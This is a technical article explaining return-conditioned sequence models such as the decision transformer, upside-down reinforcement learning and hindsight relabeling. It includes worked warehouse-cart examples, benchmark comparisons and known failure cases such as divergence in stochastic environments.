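# Return-conditioned sequence models and planning by conditioning on success

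## Returns, policies and conditional prediction

A return-conditioned sequence model is a neural network that learns from recordings of past behavior to predict which action came next, given what had happened so far and how well the episode eventually turned out. Training scores only the accuracy of these predictions. To get good behavior, a user specifies a good outcome, has the model predict which action would have come next in an episode that ended that way, and carries out that action. The best-known example is the decision transformer of 2021. The idea developed within reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, and most of its vocabulary comes from that field.

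### States, actions and returns

Suppose a delivery cart moves around a warehouse whose floor plan is divided into cells. The *state* is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next, such as which cell the cart is in and whether it is carrying a parcel. An *action* is one choice, such as moving a cell north. After each action the cart receives a *reward*, which is a number, here −1 for an ordinary move and +10 for the move that brings it to the loading dock. An *episode* is one run from start to finish, and a *trajectory* is the record of its states, actions and rewards in order.

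If the cart needs four moves to reach the dock, its rewards are −1, −1, −1 and +10. The *return* is their sum, 7. The *return-to-go* is the sum from the present step to the end, so it is 7 before the first move, then 8, then 9, then 10 before the last. It rises here because the sum no longer includes the penalties already received. Each value is also the previous value minus the reward just received (7 minus −1 is 8), and a decision transformer uses this subtraction when it runs.

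*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a book-length overview of the field, defines the return more generally, using a discount factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards more the later they arrive. At a factor of 0.99, a final reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. For episodes of known length, the factor can be 1, which makes the return a plain sum of rewards.

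A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. It may be deterministic ("at the pillar, always go north") or probabilistic ("at the pillar, go north three times in ten and east otherwise"). It is usually written P(action | state), where the bar means "given". Two runs of the same policy can earn different returns because of randomness in the policy or in the world, as when a wheel slips on a wet floor. The standard aim of reinforcement learning is therefore to find a policy with the highest average return.

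### Learning from a fixed record

Many reinforcement learners improve by trial and error, but return-conditioned models mostly start from *offline data*, a fixed collection of trajectories that the learner cannot add to, such as last year's logs from the warehouse. The *behavior policy* is the rule or mixture of rules that produced the actions in those logs. If two human operators and an old routing program took turns driving the cart, the behavior policy is a blend of all three, including their bad habits. Murphy explains that a learner limited to such data cannot find out what would have followed an action that nobody took. If the cart never went west at the pillar, for example, the logs contain no record of what happens when it does.

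*Behavior cloning*, the simplest way to use a record, trains a model to copy the recorded actions regardless of outcome. If the operators went east at the pillar in 70% of the logs, the clone goes east there 70% of the time. This makes sense when an expert produced the data, but if some operators were careful and others careless, the clone copies both.

*Dynamic programming* instead computes the value of a state from the values of the states that follow it, starting at the end and working back. From the cell next to the dock, the cart can collect 10, so that cell is worth 10. The cell before it is worth −1 + 10 = 9, and the one before that is worth 8. At a fork where one branch leads to a cell worth 8 and the other to a cell worth 3, the better move is toward the 8, so the fork is worth −1 + 8 = 7. When the next state is random, the calculation averages over the possible next states. Q-learning,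 a standard algorithm, applies the same step to recorded data. It estimates the return that will follow each pair of state and action, and repeatedly corrects that estimate toward the observed reward plus the value of the best action in the next state.

Q-learning can do this with single steps, even when they come from episodes that went badly. In *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) identify the basic difference as that return conditioning uses information about whole trajectories, while dynamic programming works on individual transitions. A return-conditioned model is trained much more like a behavior-cloning model. Murphy describes the decision transformer as behavior cloning with one extra input, the return-to-go.

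The predicting network is usually an *autoregressive sequence model*, which predicts the next item in a sequence from all the items before it, adds an item to the sequence, and predicts again. For example, a language model might read "the cart is at the loading" and continue with "dock". *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) describes text generation in terms of states and actions: the state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the "world" only appends that token to the text.

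Conversely, when a trajectory is written as a sequence of returns, states and actions, predicting the next action becomes the same sort of problem as predicting the next word. The model sees the whole sequence, which helps when several policies produced the logs. In that case, as Russo notes, the current situation alone may not be enough to tell which action is likely, so the state has to include the history. In the warehouse, the cart's earlier moves may reveal which operator was driving.

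### The conditioning formula

An *outcome-conditioned predictor* is a model that predicts actions or states given a stated outcome, which might be a return, a goal or a label that reads "success". For actions, the quantity that it tries to learn obeys this formula:

**P(action | state, outcome) = P(action | state) × P(outcome | state, action) / P(outcome | state)**

This is Bayes' rule, and it takes only one step to derive. In a given state, the probability that a certain action *and* a certain outcome both occur can be written in two ways:

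P(action | state) × P(outcome | state, action) = P(outcome | state) × P(action | state, outcome)

Dividing both sides by P(outcome | state) gives the formula.

The probabilities all describe the recorded behavior. P(action | state) is the behavior policy, which a perfect clone would copy. P(outcome | state, action) is how often the outcome followed when the behavior policy took that action, and P(outcome | state) is how often it followed from that state across all actions. Conditioning on the outcome multiplies each action's probability under the behavior policy by the ratio P(outcome | state, action) / P(outcome | state). This weight is above 1 for actions that led to the outcome more often than average and below 1 for actions that led to it less often. An action that the behavior policy never took keeps a probability of zero, since no finite weight can raise it.

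P(outcome | state, action) also depends on what happened *after* the action, and in the data the behavior policy made those later choices too. Suppose going north at the pillar opens a shortcut, but the operators nearly always missed the next turn and lost time. Fast deliveries then rarely followed a move north, so conditioning on a fast delivery gives north little weight, even though it is the best choice for a driver who knows the next turn.

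The model can learn the left-hand side from data without calculating the right-hand side. In the setup that Brandfonbrener and colleagues analyze, the model receives a state and the return of the episode it came from, and the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded action. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, this loss is smallest when the model's predictions equal the left-hand side. The formula therefore describes what an ideal network would learn. A real network trained on finite logs approximates it, and the approximation is likely to be worst where the stated outcome is rare.

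### A worked example

The smallest useful case has one state, two actions and one step. The behavior policy picks action A 90% of the time and action B 10%. A succeeds 20% of the time and B 80%. The expected counts in 1,000 recorded episodes are as follows.

| Action | Episodes | Successes | Share of all episodes | Share of successful episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 180 | 90% | 69.2% |
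| B | 100 | 80 | 10% | 30.8% |
| Both | 1,000 | 260 | 100% | 100% |

The overall success rate is 26%, and a behavior clone would match it. When we condition on success, the formula gives B a probability of 0.10 × 0.80 / 0.26, or 30.8%, which is the share of successes that used B (80 of 260). The weight on B is 0.80 / 0.26, about 3.1, and the weight on A is 0.20 / 0.26, about 0.77. Russo calls the resulting rule the *success-conditioned policy*. It takes each action as often as the behavior policy took it in successful episodes. Its success rate is 0.692 × 20% + 0.308 × 80%, or 38.5%.

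That is better than 26%, and it requires no value estimates or search for a better action. But it is still far below the 80% that comes from always choosing B.

The table contains enough information to avoid this shortfall. B succeeds in 80 of 100 tries and A in 180 of 900, so a learner that compared those two rates would choose B every time. Conditioning on success instead gives each action's share of the successful episodes, and most of those contain A because the behavior policy tried A nine times as often. Writing the probabilities as odds separates the two influences. The recorded odds of B against A are 1 to 9, and B's success rate is four times A's, so the odds among successes are 4 to 9, which still favor A.

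The same results hold if the outcome is a return instead of a label. If success pays a reward of 1 and failure pays 0, success is a return of 1. The return that a user gives the model at run time is the *target return*, and a target of 1 produces the 30.8% above. The user can also set a target of 0. Of the 740 failures, 20 came from B, so the model would then choose B 2.7% of the time and succeed in 21.6% of episodes, which is worse than the clone. One trained predictor contains both policies, and the preference for success comes from the target return that the user supplies.

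### Planning as inference

Planning by assuming success and inferring the actions is older than any of these models. Attias (2003), in *Planning by Probabilistic Inference*, treated actions as hidden variables with prior probabilities, and planned by computing their probabilities given that the goal is reached within a set number of steps. Toussaint, in *Probabilistic inference as a model of planned behavior*, drew a parallel with perception, noting that the methods used to infer the state of the world from sensor readings can also infer actions. The fullest account is Levine's (2018) review, *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, which adds to each time step a yes-or-no variable meaning "this step was optimal" and sets the probability of "yes" to the exponential of the reward. The actions are then inferred on the assumption that every such variable is "yes". If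 each action has only one possible result, a trajectory with one more point of total reward comes out about 2.7 times as probable. The inference runs backward from the last step, and Levine shows that on a logarithmic scale it amounts to a softened form of dynamic programming. A return-conditioned model skips that backward pass and learns the conditional probabilities directly from logged data. The prior differs as well, since Levine assumes for simplicity that all actions are equally likely beforehand, while a model trained on logs starts from the behavior policy's action probabilities. This makes a large difference in the A/B example, where replacing the behavior policy's 90/10 split with even odds would make the same formula choose B 80% of the time and succeed in 68% of episodes.

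## How a decision transformer is trained and run

In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained the type of transformer behind the GPT language models on recorded trajectories instead of text. A transformer is a network in which each position in a sequence draws information from other positions, in proportions that depend on what those positions contain. The GPT version is autoregressive, so each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions.

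### Tokens and training

Each time step becomes three tokens, in this order: the return-to-go, the state and the action. A trajectory then reads return-to-go 1, state 1, action 1, return-to-go 2, and so on. The return-to-go wasn't known during recording, so Chen and colleagues computed it afterwards from the finished episode. They used it instead of the reward because a reward describes only what has already happened, and the model needs an input where a user can later specify a desired future.

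A return is a single number and a game screen is an image, so each kind of token passes through its own small input layer, which turns it into a list of 128 numbers. The three tokens of a time step also share a learned marker of that step's position in the episode. The network receives the last K steps, or 3K tokens. K was 20 for most of the simulated robots, 30 for most of the Atari games and 50 for Pong. The networks are tiny by the standards of language models, with three layers for the robots and six for Atari.

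The network predicts each action from the position of the state token just before it. That position has access to the current return-to-go, the current state and the earlier steps, but not to the action itself. A 20-step excerpt therefore yields 20 predictions at once. Training compares each prediction with the recorded action and adjusts the weights to reduce the average error. Only errors in predicted actions are used. Chen and colleagues also tried predicting states and returns but saw no improvement.

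For actions chosen from a list, such as joystick moves, training uses the log-probability loss that leads an ideal network to the conditioning formula. For continuous actions, such as motor torques, Chen and colleagues used squared error, for which the best output is the average of the recorded actions that fit the context. If half the successful operators steered left around a pillar and half steered right, the average action would send the cart straight into it. The context reduces this problem, since the preceding steps usually show which way the cart was already turning.

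### The run-time loop

To run the model, a user picks a target return. The program enters it as the first return-to-go, followed by the starting state, and the network outputs an action. The environment carries out the action and produces a reward and a new state. The program then subtracts the reward from the return-to-go, appends the new tokens, drops anything older than K steps and calls the network again. The weights stay fixed, and the program does not search over alternatives.

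Suppose the warehouse cart is again four moves from the dock, with a target return of 7 and K set to 2, and its wheels slip on the second move.

| Step | Return-to-go supplied | Moves from dock | Highest return-to-go possible | Result of the action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 4 | 7 | Cart advances | −1 |
| 2 | 8 | 3 | 8 | Wheels slip, cart stays put | −1 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 8 | Cart advances | −1 |

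At step 1 the input is the number 7 and the starting cell. At step 2 it is 7, the starting cell, "north", 8 and the next cell. By step 3 the oldest triple has dropped out, which leaves 8, the cell, "north", 9 and the same cell again. No recorded episode can contain a return-to-go of 9 at three moves from the dock, where the maximum is 8. The subtraction raised the return-to-go by one point even though the cart got no closer to the dock. The training loss never covered this pair, so the network's output depends on how it generalizes. The mismatch persists after step 3, when the return-to-go is 10 and the cart is two moves away, where the maximum is 9.

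The user also has to choose a target return, which is in effect one more setting to tune. Chen and colleagues set the target at expert level for two of the robots (3,600 for Hopper and 5,000 for Walker), but half of expert level worked better for HalfCheetah because returns in its datasets were relatively low. On Atari they used either the best return in the data or about five times that, depending on the game.

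### The 2021 results

The Atari training data were 500,000 transitions, 1% of those a DQN agent (an early deep Q-learning system) recorded while learning to play. The main competitor was conservative Q-learning (CQL), which adds a penalty to Q-learning that lowers the estimated values of actions rarely found in the data. In the scores below, 0 is random play and 100 is a professional human player. The cloning columns are for the same network trained without returns, on either all the data or the best tenth of it.

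| Game | Decision transformer | Same, with K = 1 | CQL | Cloning, all data | Cloning, best 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 73.9 | 211.1 | 138.9 | 28.5 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 13.6 | 104.2 | 17.3 | 6.6 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 2.5 | 111.9 | 85.2 | 2.5 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.1 |

The Breakout result, which people usually cite, is less reliable than it looks. The decision transformer leads CQL by 56, but its score is an average of three training runs with a spread of ±97.5. On Qbert it scores far below CQL and no better than plain behavior cloning. On Seaquest every method scores far below human level.

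The other main test was D4RL, a public collection of recorded data for offline reinforcement learning. Its locomotion tasks use three simulated robots (Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker), with 100 standing for an expert's score. Over nine datasets the decision transformer averaged 74.7, against 63.9 for CQL and 46.4 for cloning. The average hides a pattern that appears when the datasets are grouped by how they were made:

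| Data | Decision transformer | CQL | Cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium: one policy at about a third of expert score | 61.4 | 60.5 | 61.4 |
| Medium-replay: everything an agent recorded while training up to medium level | 62.0 | 40.5 | 22.9 |
| Medium-expert: equal parts medium and expert | 100.8 | 90.7 | 58.7 |

Conditioning on a high return helped much more than copying the behavior in the data when good and bad behavior were mixed, but it gained nothing when a single policy produced all the data. The decision transformer's lead over CQL comes mostly from two of the nine datasets, the medium-replay sets for Hopper (82.7 against 48.6) and Walker (66.6 against 26.7).

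One experiment clearly favors return conditioning over Q-learning. Chen and colleagues took the Hopper data and moved all the reward to the last step of each episode. The score of CQL, a Q-learning method, fell from 111.0 to 9.0 on medium-expert data and from 48.6 to 2.0 on medium-replay data, while the decision transformer's scores changed little (107.6 to 107.3, and 82.7 to 78.5). Q-learning has to pass the final reward back through the episode one step at a time, whereas the decision transformer's data already labels every step with the episode's final result.

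The K = 1 column gives scores for a network that receives only the current return-to-go and state. The Pong score drops from 106.1 to 2.5, even though each Atari state already includes several recent frames. Chen and colleagues suggest that earlier steps let the network identify which policy was acting. This hypothesis fits the training data, since the DQN agent's policy kept changing as it learned, but they did not test it separately.

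### Does the model do more than filter?

If conditioning helps mainly when the data are mixed, the model may just be copying the good episodes. To test this, Chen and colleagues introduced *percentile behavior cloning*, which ranks episodes by return and clones only the top X% of time steps. On D4RL it did as well as the decision transformer. Over eight medium and medium-replay datasets, this time including a fourth robot task called Reacher, cloning the top 10% averaged 56.7, compared with 56.1 for the decision transformer and 39.5 for cloning all the data.

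The same method did poorly on Atari. Cloning the best 10% of the data scored 28.5 on Breakout against 267.5 for the decision transformer, and 2.5 on Pong against 106.1. The likely reason is a shortage of data, since a tenth of 500,000 transitions is only 50,000. Cloning improved as it used more of the data. On Pong, the score rose from 2.5 with the top 10% to 13.3 with 25%, 72.7 with 40% and 85.2 with all of it.

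We should expect the near-tie on D4RL, because with unlimited data, a perfect model conditioned on a return and a perfect clone of the episodes with that return would learn the same policy. Both estimate how often each action occurred in those episodes. When good episodes are scarce, the decision transformer estimates that policy better because it also trains on the poor episodes, and much of what they contain (how the ball bounces, which moves tend to follow which) carries over to the good ones.

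A decision transformer also filters data more finely than percentile cloning in one respect. Suppose the cart wastes ten moves and then drives perfectly to the dock. Percentile cloning discards the whole episode because its total return is poor. But the return-to-go over the last few steps is as high as in any other episode, so a decision transformer can learn from those steps as examples of good driving. Whether this lets it outdo the best behavior in its data is a separate question, on which Chen and colleagues offered only a small demonstration with random walks on a graph.

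They do not consider percentile cloning practical, because finding the right X requires testing several policies in the environment. The objection is fair, but it also applies to some extent to choosing the decision transformer's target return.

### Predicting everything, then searching

In the same month, *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem* (Janner, Li and Levine, 2021) presented the Trajectory Transformer, which uses the sequence model differently, to predict every part of the trajectory: states, actions, rewards and returns-to-go. Janner and colleagues assign each number to a bin so that the network can treat it as a token, like a word. If a state consists of three numbers and an action of two, one time step takes seven tokens, counting the reward and the return-to-go.

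Here the model predicts the return, so the user doesn't have to set a target. To choose an action, the program generates several possible continuations from the current state, keeps those with the highest sum of predicted reward so far and predicted return-to-go, then extends them and prunes again. This is *beam search*, a standard way of generating text, except that it ranks sequences by predicted reward instead of probability. The program carries out the first action of the highest-ranked sequence, then searches again from the new state.

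Search over a learned model often goes wrong because it finds actions for which the model wrongly predicts excellent results. Janner and colleagues limit this by drawing the candidate actions from the model itself, so the search mostly considers actions that resemble the data. The predicted returns-to-go, however, describe what the behavior policy went on to earn, which may be much less than the planner could earn from the same state. Janner and colleagues found these predictions good enough to guide the search in many environments, but values learned by dynamic programming did better in the hardest tasks, where rewards are rare.

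Over 100 steps, the model's predicted run of a simulated robot looked the same as an actual run, while a conventional model that predicts one step at a time drifted into physically impossible poses. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) classes both transformers as "trajectory optimization", but the name fits only this one, because a decision transformer never compares two trajectories when it runs.

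### Is the transformer needed?

*RvS* (Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021), short for reinforcement learning via supervised learning, replaces the sequence model with a network of two fully connected layers. The network receives the current state and a desired outcome, but no history. The outcome is either a goal state or the average reward over the rest of the episode. This method was competitive with the decision transformer and with methods based on dynamic programming in every group of tasks tested. So on these benchmarks, most of the benefit comes from conditioning on the outcome rather than from the transformer.

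This seems to conflict with the collapse at K = 1, but Emmons and colleagues did not test Atari, where Chen and colleagues found that a simple network without history did worse. History probably matters only for some kinds of data.

The simple network needed careful tuning. It also had to be larger than is usual in reinforcement learning, presumably because one network has to represent the policies for bad outcomes as well as good ones. Emmons and colleagues also found that predicting a probability for each of a set of discrete actions matched or beat predicting a single bell curve, which fits the worry that a single bell curve would average left and right turns. On recordings of people operating a robot arm in a kitchen, a network's error on held-out data only loosely predicted how well it would act.

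Return conditioning does not always beat behavior cloning. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) simulated a shop that has 20 periods to sell 30 perishable items. When trained on 500 episodes from a sensible pricing rule, the RvS network earned 97.0% of the best possible return, behavior cloning 96.8%, a simplified decision transformer 96.3% and CQL 92.6%. When Rawat made the recorded prices nearly random, both return-conditioned models fell to 86%, while cloning stayed at 95% or above. Emmons and colleagues had also found their method, RvS, comparatively weak on random data.

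### Where the method stands now

By 2026 the original decision transformer is a baseline that newer methods routinely beat. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) compares eleven methods on the nine D4RL locomotion datasets. Dividing its totals by nine gives the decision transformer an average of 76.2, about the same as two widely used value-based methods, implicit Q-learning (76.5) and TD3+BC (75.3). Eight of the nine decision transformer scores are identical to those published in 2021, so the comparison is partly a historical record. Newer sequence architectures such as the Long-Short Decision Transformer of 2025 reach about 82. The larger gains come from reintroducing Q-learning. QT and QCS, two transformers whose training also pushes their actions toward higher estimated values, score about 90, and the paper's own Q-Align DT scores 95.2.

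That improvement makes the achieved return follow the target less closely. Yang and Zhang requested a range of returns from each model and measured how far the results fell from the request. The typical error was 21 points for the decision transformer and 33 to 34 for QCS and QT, which tend to choose the highest-value actions whatever the target. It was 9 for Q-Align DT, which they trained so that higher targets produce higher-value actions. Their results also cast doubt on Chen and colleagues' early report that the achieved return on HalfCheetah followed the target almost perfectly. Yang and Zhang found that changing the target there made almost no difference.

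The decision transformer trails value-based methods most in AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must find its way through a maze and earns a reward only at the goal. On the two medium-sized mazes, the decision transformer scores 4.3 and 1.2, while implicit Q-learning scores 71.2 and 70. RvS scores 4.5 and 7.7 in the same comparison. Those scores are presumably for the version that conditions on returns, because Emmons and colleagues beat every dynamic programming method they tried in AntMaze by giving the network the goal's location. A return of 1 specifies that the robot should succeed, but not where it should go.

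In *DT-JEPA*, Ni, Ni and colleagues (2026) similarly criticize returns in general, because very different futures can add up to the same number. Their model conditions on a learned summary of the likely future instead. On robot tasks with reward functions absent from pretraining, it averaged 87.3, compared with 66.6 for a return-conditioned decision transformer. Part of that gain comes from a Q-function used in fine-tuning. Without it, the model scored 80.4.

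Small differences in these tables are weak evidence that one method is better than another, because papers can report very different scores for the same method on the same data. For TD3+BC on the medium Hopper data, Yang and Zhang list 59.3 and Ni and colleagues list 82.6. For QT on one of the medium mazes, the two papers list 78.6 and 19.8.

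## Upside-down reinforcement learning and hindsight relabeling

About eighteen months before the decision transformer appeared, *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) proposed a network that takes a return as input and outputs an action. This reverses Q-learning, in which the network takes an action as input and outputs the expected return. Schmidhuber's network also receives a *horizon*, the number of steps in which to obtain the return, so a full command is "get this much reward in this many steps".

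The horizon can change which action is correct. *Training Agents Using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) gives a toy example in which one action earns 2 points but leads to a state where the next move loses 1 point, and another action earns 1 point and ends the episode. To get a return of 1, the agent should take the second action if the horizon is one step and the first if it is two.

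Any stretch of an episode provides a training example. The program adds up the rewards, counts the steps, and treats the action at the start of the stretch as the correct response to a command to earn that much reward in that many steps. Schmidhuber points out that a single run of 1,000 steps yields about half a million examples this way.

### The training loop

A decision transformer learns from a fixed record, but an upside-down learner collects its own data. Srivastava and colleagues built the first full version, which works as follows:

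1. Run some episodes with random actions and store them in a buffer.
2. Train the network to predict each recorded action from the state, the return-to-go and the number of steps left.
3. Select the stored episodes with the highest returns. Set the new horizon to their average length, and draw the new target return at random between their average return and one standard deviation above it.
4. Run new episodes with these commands, updating the target return as a decision transformer does and subtracting 1 from the horizon after each step.
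5. Add the new episodes to the buffer, keep only the best ones, and go back to step 2.

If the selected episodes last 50 steps on average and earn an average of 100 points with a standard deviation of 20, the next commands specify 100 to 120 points in 50 steps. The network has to generalize slightly beyond its training data, and randomness in its actions helps it find better behavior. Only steps 3 and 5 push the agent toward high returns, since step 2 just trains prediction.

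Srivastava and colleagues encountered two practical problems. Subtracting a negative reward can raise the target above any achievable return, as happened with the warehouse cart, so during evaluation they capped the target at an estimate of the environment's highest possible return. The cap is the same in every state, so the target can still be too high for the current state. The second problem was that an ordinary network could predict many actions correctly without using the command, especially early on, when the stored episodes were all alike. Training became more reliable when they used layers that multiply the command with features of the state.

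### Results, including delayed rewards

Srivastava and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks, with 20 runs of each algorithm per task. In LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, the method did about as well as DQN but worse than A2C, which trains a policy and a value estimate together. It clearly beat both in TakeCover, a game of dodging fireballs. In Swimmer, where the agent controls a three-link swimming robot, it beat two of three established methods and matched the third. It learned to balance a double pendulum much more slowly than its competitors, and some runs never solved the task. Other methods had already solved these problems, so the results show only that the method is workable.

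Srivastava and colleagues then moved all the reward to the last step of each episode. The established methods became unstable, learned very slowly or failed. On LunarLander, only a version of A2C still performed well, and only with a few of the settings they tried. The upside-down learner kept most of its performance and improved on the pendulum task. The decision transformer later showed the same advantage on Hopper.

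One trained LunarLander agent also followed commands for lower returns. Over a range of targets, the correlation between requested and achieved returns was about 0.98, even though most of its later training episodes had scored near the maximum. Some other agents could not produce very low returns on command.

### Turning a failed episode into a correct example

Suppose the warehouse cart sets out for the loading dock, takes a wrong turn and ends up at the charging station. The episode fails as an attempt to reach the dock, but its moves are a correct example of how to reach the charging station. *Hindsight relabeling* treats the outcome an episode reached as if it had been the goal, so here it replaces "loading dock" with "charging station". The idea goes back to work by Leslie Kaelbling in 1993, and upside-down reinforcement learning applies it to returns and horizons. A learner's method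 determines what it can safely conclude from the new label.

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) used relabeling to train a Q-learning network that also takes the goal as an input. The method stores each step of an episode twice, once with the original goal and once with a goal the episode did reach, and recalculates the reward for the second copy. This is valid because the goal affects which actions the agent chooses but not what those actions do. For example, a move from one cell to the next shows how the warehouse works regardless of where the cart was headed.

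Andrychowicz and colleagues demonstrated the benefit of hindsight relabeling on a puzzle in which the agent sees a row of bits and flips one at a time to match a target row. The agent loses a point at every step until the rows match. With 40 bits there are about a trillion possible rows, so an agent that starts by acting at random will practically never see a success. DQN alone solved the puzzle with up to 13 bits, and DQN with relabeling solved it with up to 50. They also used the method to train a simulated robot arm to push, slide and lift objects, and the trained policies worked on a physical arm.

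In *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*, Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019) dropped the value function and trained the policy only to imitate relabeled episodes. Their algorithm, *goal-conditioned supervised learning* (GCSL), runs the current policy toward various goals, relabels every episode with the states it reached, trains the policy to copy the actions, and repeats. If the cart was at the charging station seven moves after some action, GCSL treats that action as correct for the command "be at the charging station in seven moves". The command includes the number of moves, and success depends only on where the cart is at the end, so a roundabout route counts as much as a direct one.

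Ghosh and colleagues reported that GCSL outperformed value-based and policy-gradient methods on several robotic tasks. They also proved a lower bound on its performance:

**J(π) ≥ J_GCSL(π) − 4T(T − 1)α² + C**

Here J(π) is the probability that policy π ends at the commanded goal, J_GCSL(π) measures how well π predicts the relabeled actions, and T is the episode length. α is the largest difference between π and the policy that collected the data, and C does not depend on π. Better imitation therefore raises a lower bound on the success rate, as long as π stays close to the data-collecting policy. But the bound can be very low. In a 50-step episode, an α of 0.01 lowers it by 0.98, nearly the full range of a probability.

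A stronger guarantee requires that actions have fixed results and that the data-collecting policy has some chance of trying every action. Under these conditions, the policy that best imitates the relabeled data is also the best at reaching goals.

### Why the loop can move away from the best policy

In *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets*, Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2022) proved that the loop can fail when actions have random results. In terms of the warehouse, their one-step counterexample has a cart at a fork on a wet floor. The cart has a 60% chance of entering the lane it steers toward and a 40% chance of sliding into the other. Each lane is the commanded goal half the time. The best policy always steers toward the commanded lane and succeeds 60% of the time.

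If training starts from this policy, 1,000 episodes come out as follows on average:

| Steering | Episodes | End in left lane | End in right lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 500 | 300 | 200 |
| Right | 500 | 200 | 300 |

Relabeling turns all 500 episodes that ended in the left lane into correct examples of reaching it, including the 200 in which the cart steered right and slid. A perfect imitator of these examples steers left only 60% of the time when the command is "left lane", so its success rate is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%. One round of training therefore lowers the best policy's success rate from 60% to 52%. Further rounds keep it there, because half of all episodes still steer each way. A policy that starts out steering at random improves from 50% to 52% and stops there too. So "diverge" here means that the policy moves away from the optimum and stays away, even with more data.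 If steering works 90% of the time, the success rate settles at 82%, and if steering always works, it settles at 100%.

The conditioning formula explains the result. Its behavior policy is now a blend of the policies for all goals, and it weights each action by how often that action led to the stated goal. When actions have fixed results, a wrong action gets a weight of zero and drops out. When results are random, a wrong action keeps some weight, so the weights must favor the right action enough to offset any preference for the wrong one in the blend. Štrupl and colleagues proved that the loop cannot approach the best policy if, in some state, two goals one step away have no best action in common and every action has some chance of reaching either goal.

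The proof leaves out the preference for high-return episodes in Srivastava and colleagues' algorithm. Schmidhuber had also recommended the simple loop only for environments without randomness. For random environments, he proposed using *expected* returns as commands, so that one lucky result would not determine the label. But when the next state is random, he estimated those expectations with dynamic programming, which brings back much of what the upside-down method was supposed to replace.

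### The averaging problem and its repair

The same year, *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) gave a more general account. It showed that imitating relabeled data amounts to averaging the policies for all the goals the agent was pursuing in a state, then reweighting the actions by how likely they are to reach a given goal. The reweighting always improves on the average, but the average may be much worse than the policy the agent already had for that goal.

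In the simplest counterexample, which has two tasks and one state, a single round lowers performance by about 13%. Such counterexamples prove that the method can miss the best policy, do worse than the policy that collected the data, and get worse with each repeated round. Larger networks and more data can't fix this, since the proofs already assume perfect learning.

The averaging hurts when different goals require different actions in the same state. It has no effect when the goals take the agent through different states, and pooling the data helps when they require similar actions. In a small navigation task, Eysenbach and colleagues commanded one goal nine times as often as another. The standard method learned a nearly optimal route to the common goal but not to the rare one, because most of the averaged actions were suited to the common goal.

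A user who cares about only one outcome can avoid the problem by commanding only that outcome during data collection. For several goals, Eysenbach and colleagues train a second network to copy the actions without seeing any goal, and use it to cancel the average:

**new policy ∝ old policy for this goal × (relabeled policy for this goal / average policy)**

The symbol ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 1. On the wet floor, when the command is "left lane", the ratio is 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2 for steering left and 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8 for steering right. Each round therefore multiplies the odds of steering left by 1.5. Starting from random steering, the policy steers left about 98% of the time after ten rounds and keeps approaching the best policy instead of stopping at 60%.

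For longer tasks, the convergence proof also requires that an episode collected for one goal be used as an example for another only if the two goals' policies were about equally likely to produce it. Eysenbach and colleagues found this restriction unnecessary in practice and left it out of their main experiments.

On the original GCSL benchmark tasks, the repair gave a median improvement of only 3%. The median improvement rose to 149% when Eysenbach and colleagues skewed the actions in the data, and to 62% when they skewed the goals. They suspect that the original benchmarks were accidentally easy because their data were close to uniform. If so, good scores on them are weak evidence of how well a method handles data in which some goals are much more common than others.

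### New instructions for failed robot attempts

Robotics researchers still use relabeling, now with goals written in ordinary language. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to vision-language-action (VLA) models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. A common way to improve such a model is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The robot attempts the same instruction several times (eight in the simulations), and training makes the actions in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. If all eight fail, they get the same score, so the model learns nothing from them.

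When a group of eight attempts has an average score below 0.8, Learning from Hindsight picks one failed attempt and gives its video and a list of the objects in the scene to a separate vision-language model. That model writes an instruction for what the robot actually did, or outputs "nothing" if the robot touched no object. For example, an attempt at "put the green container in the bowl" might become "put the tape in the bowl". The vision-language model then grades all eight attempts against the new instruction, giving 1 for success, 0 for failure and 0.5 for uncertain cases. The robot's model trains on both the original group and the relabeled one.

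The robot chose its actions under the old instruction, so training has to correct for how likely they would be under the new one. The exact correction takes the ratio of each action's probability under the new instruction to its probability under the old one, and multiplies these ratios over every step so far. In Xu and colleagues' data, the median product was about two trillionths, so most attempts would have almost no influence on training. Xu and colleagues therefore use only the current step's ratio, whose median was 0.94, and accept a small bias.

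The main test was on LIBERO-PRO, a simulated robot-arm benchmark with four sets of ten tasks. The version used keeps familiar scenes but changes what the robot has to do. Learning from Hindsight took 6 training steps to reach the level at which GRPO leveled off after about 30, so it needed about a fifth as many robot attempts. This comparison excludes the compute used to run the 235-billion-parameter vision-language model, although a 30-billion-parameter version kept most of the gain. On the one task reported for a physical arm, which involved a green container, success rose from 0% to 56% within 160 attempts, compared with 22% for GRPO.

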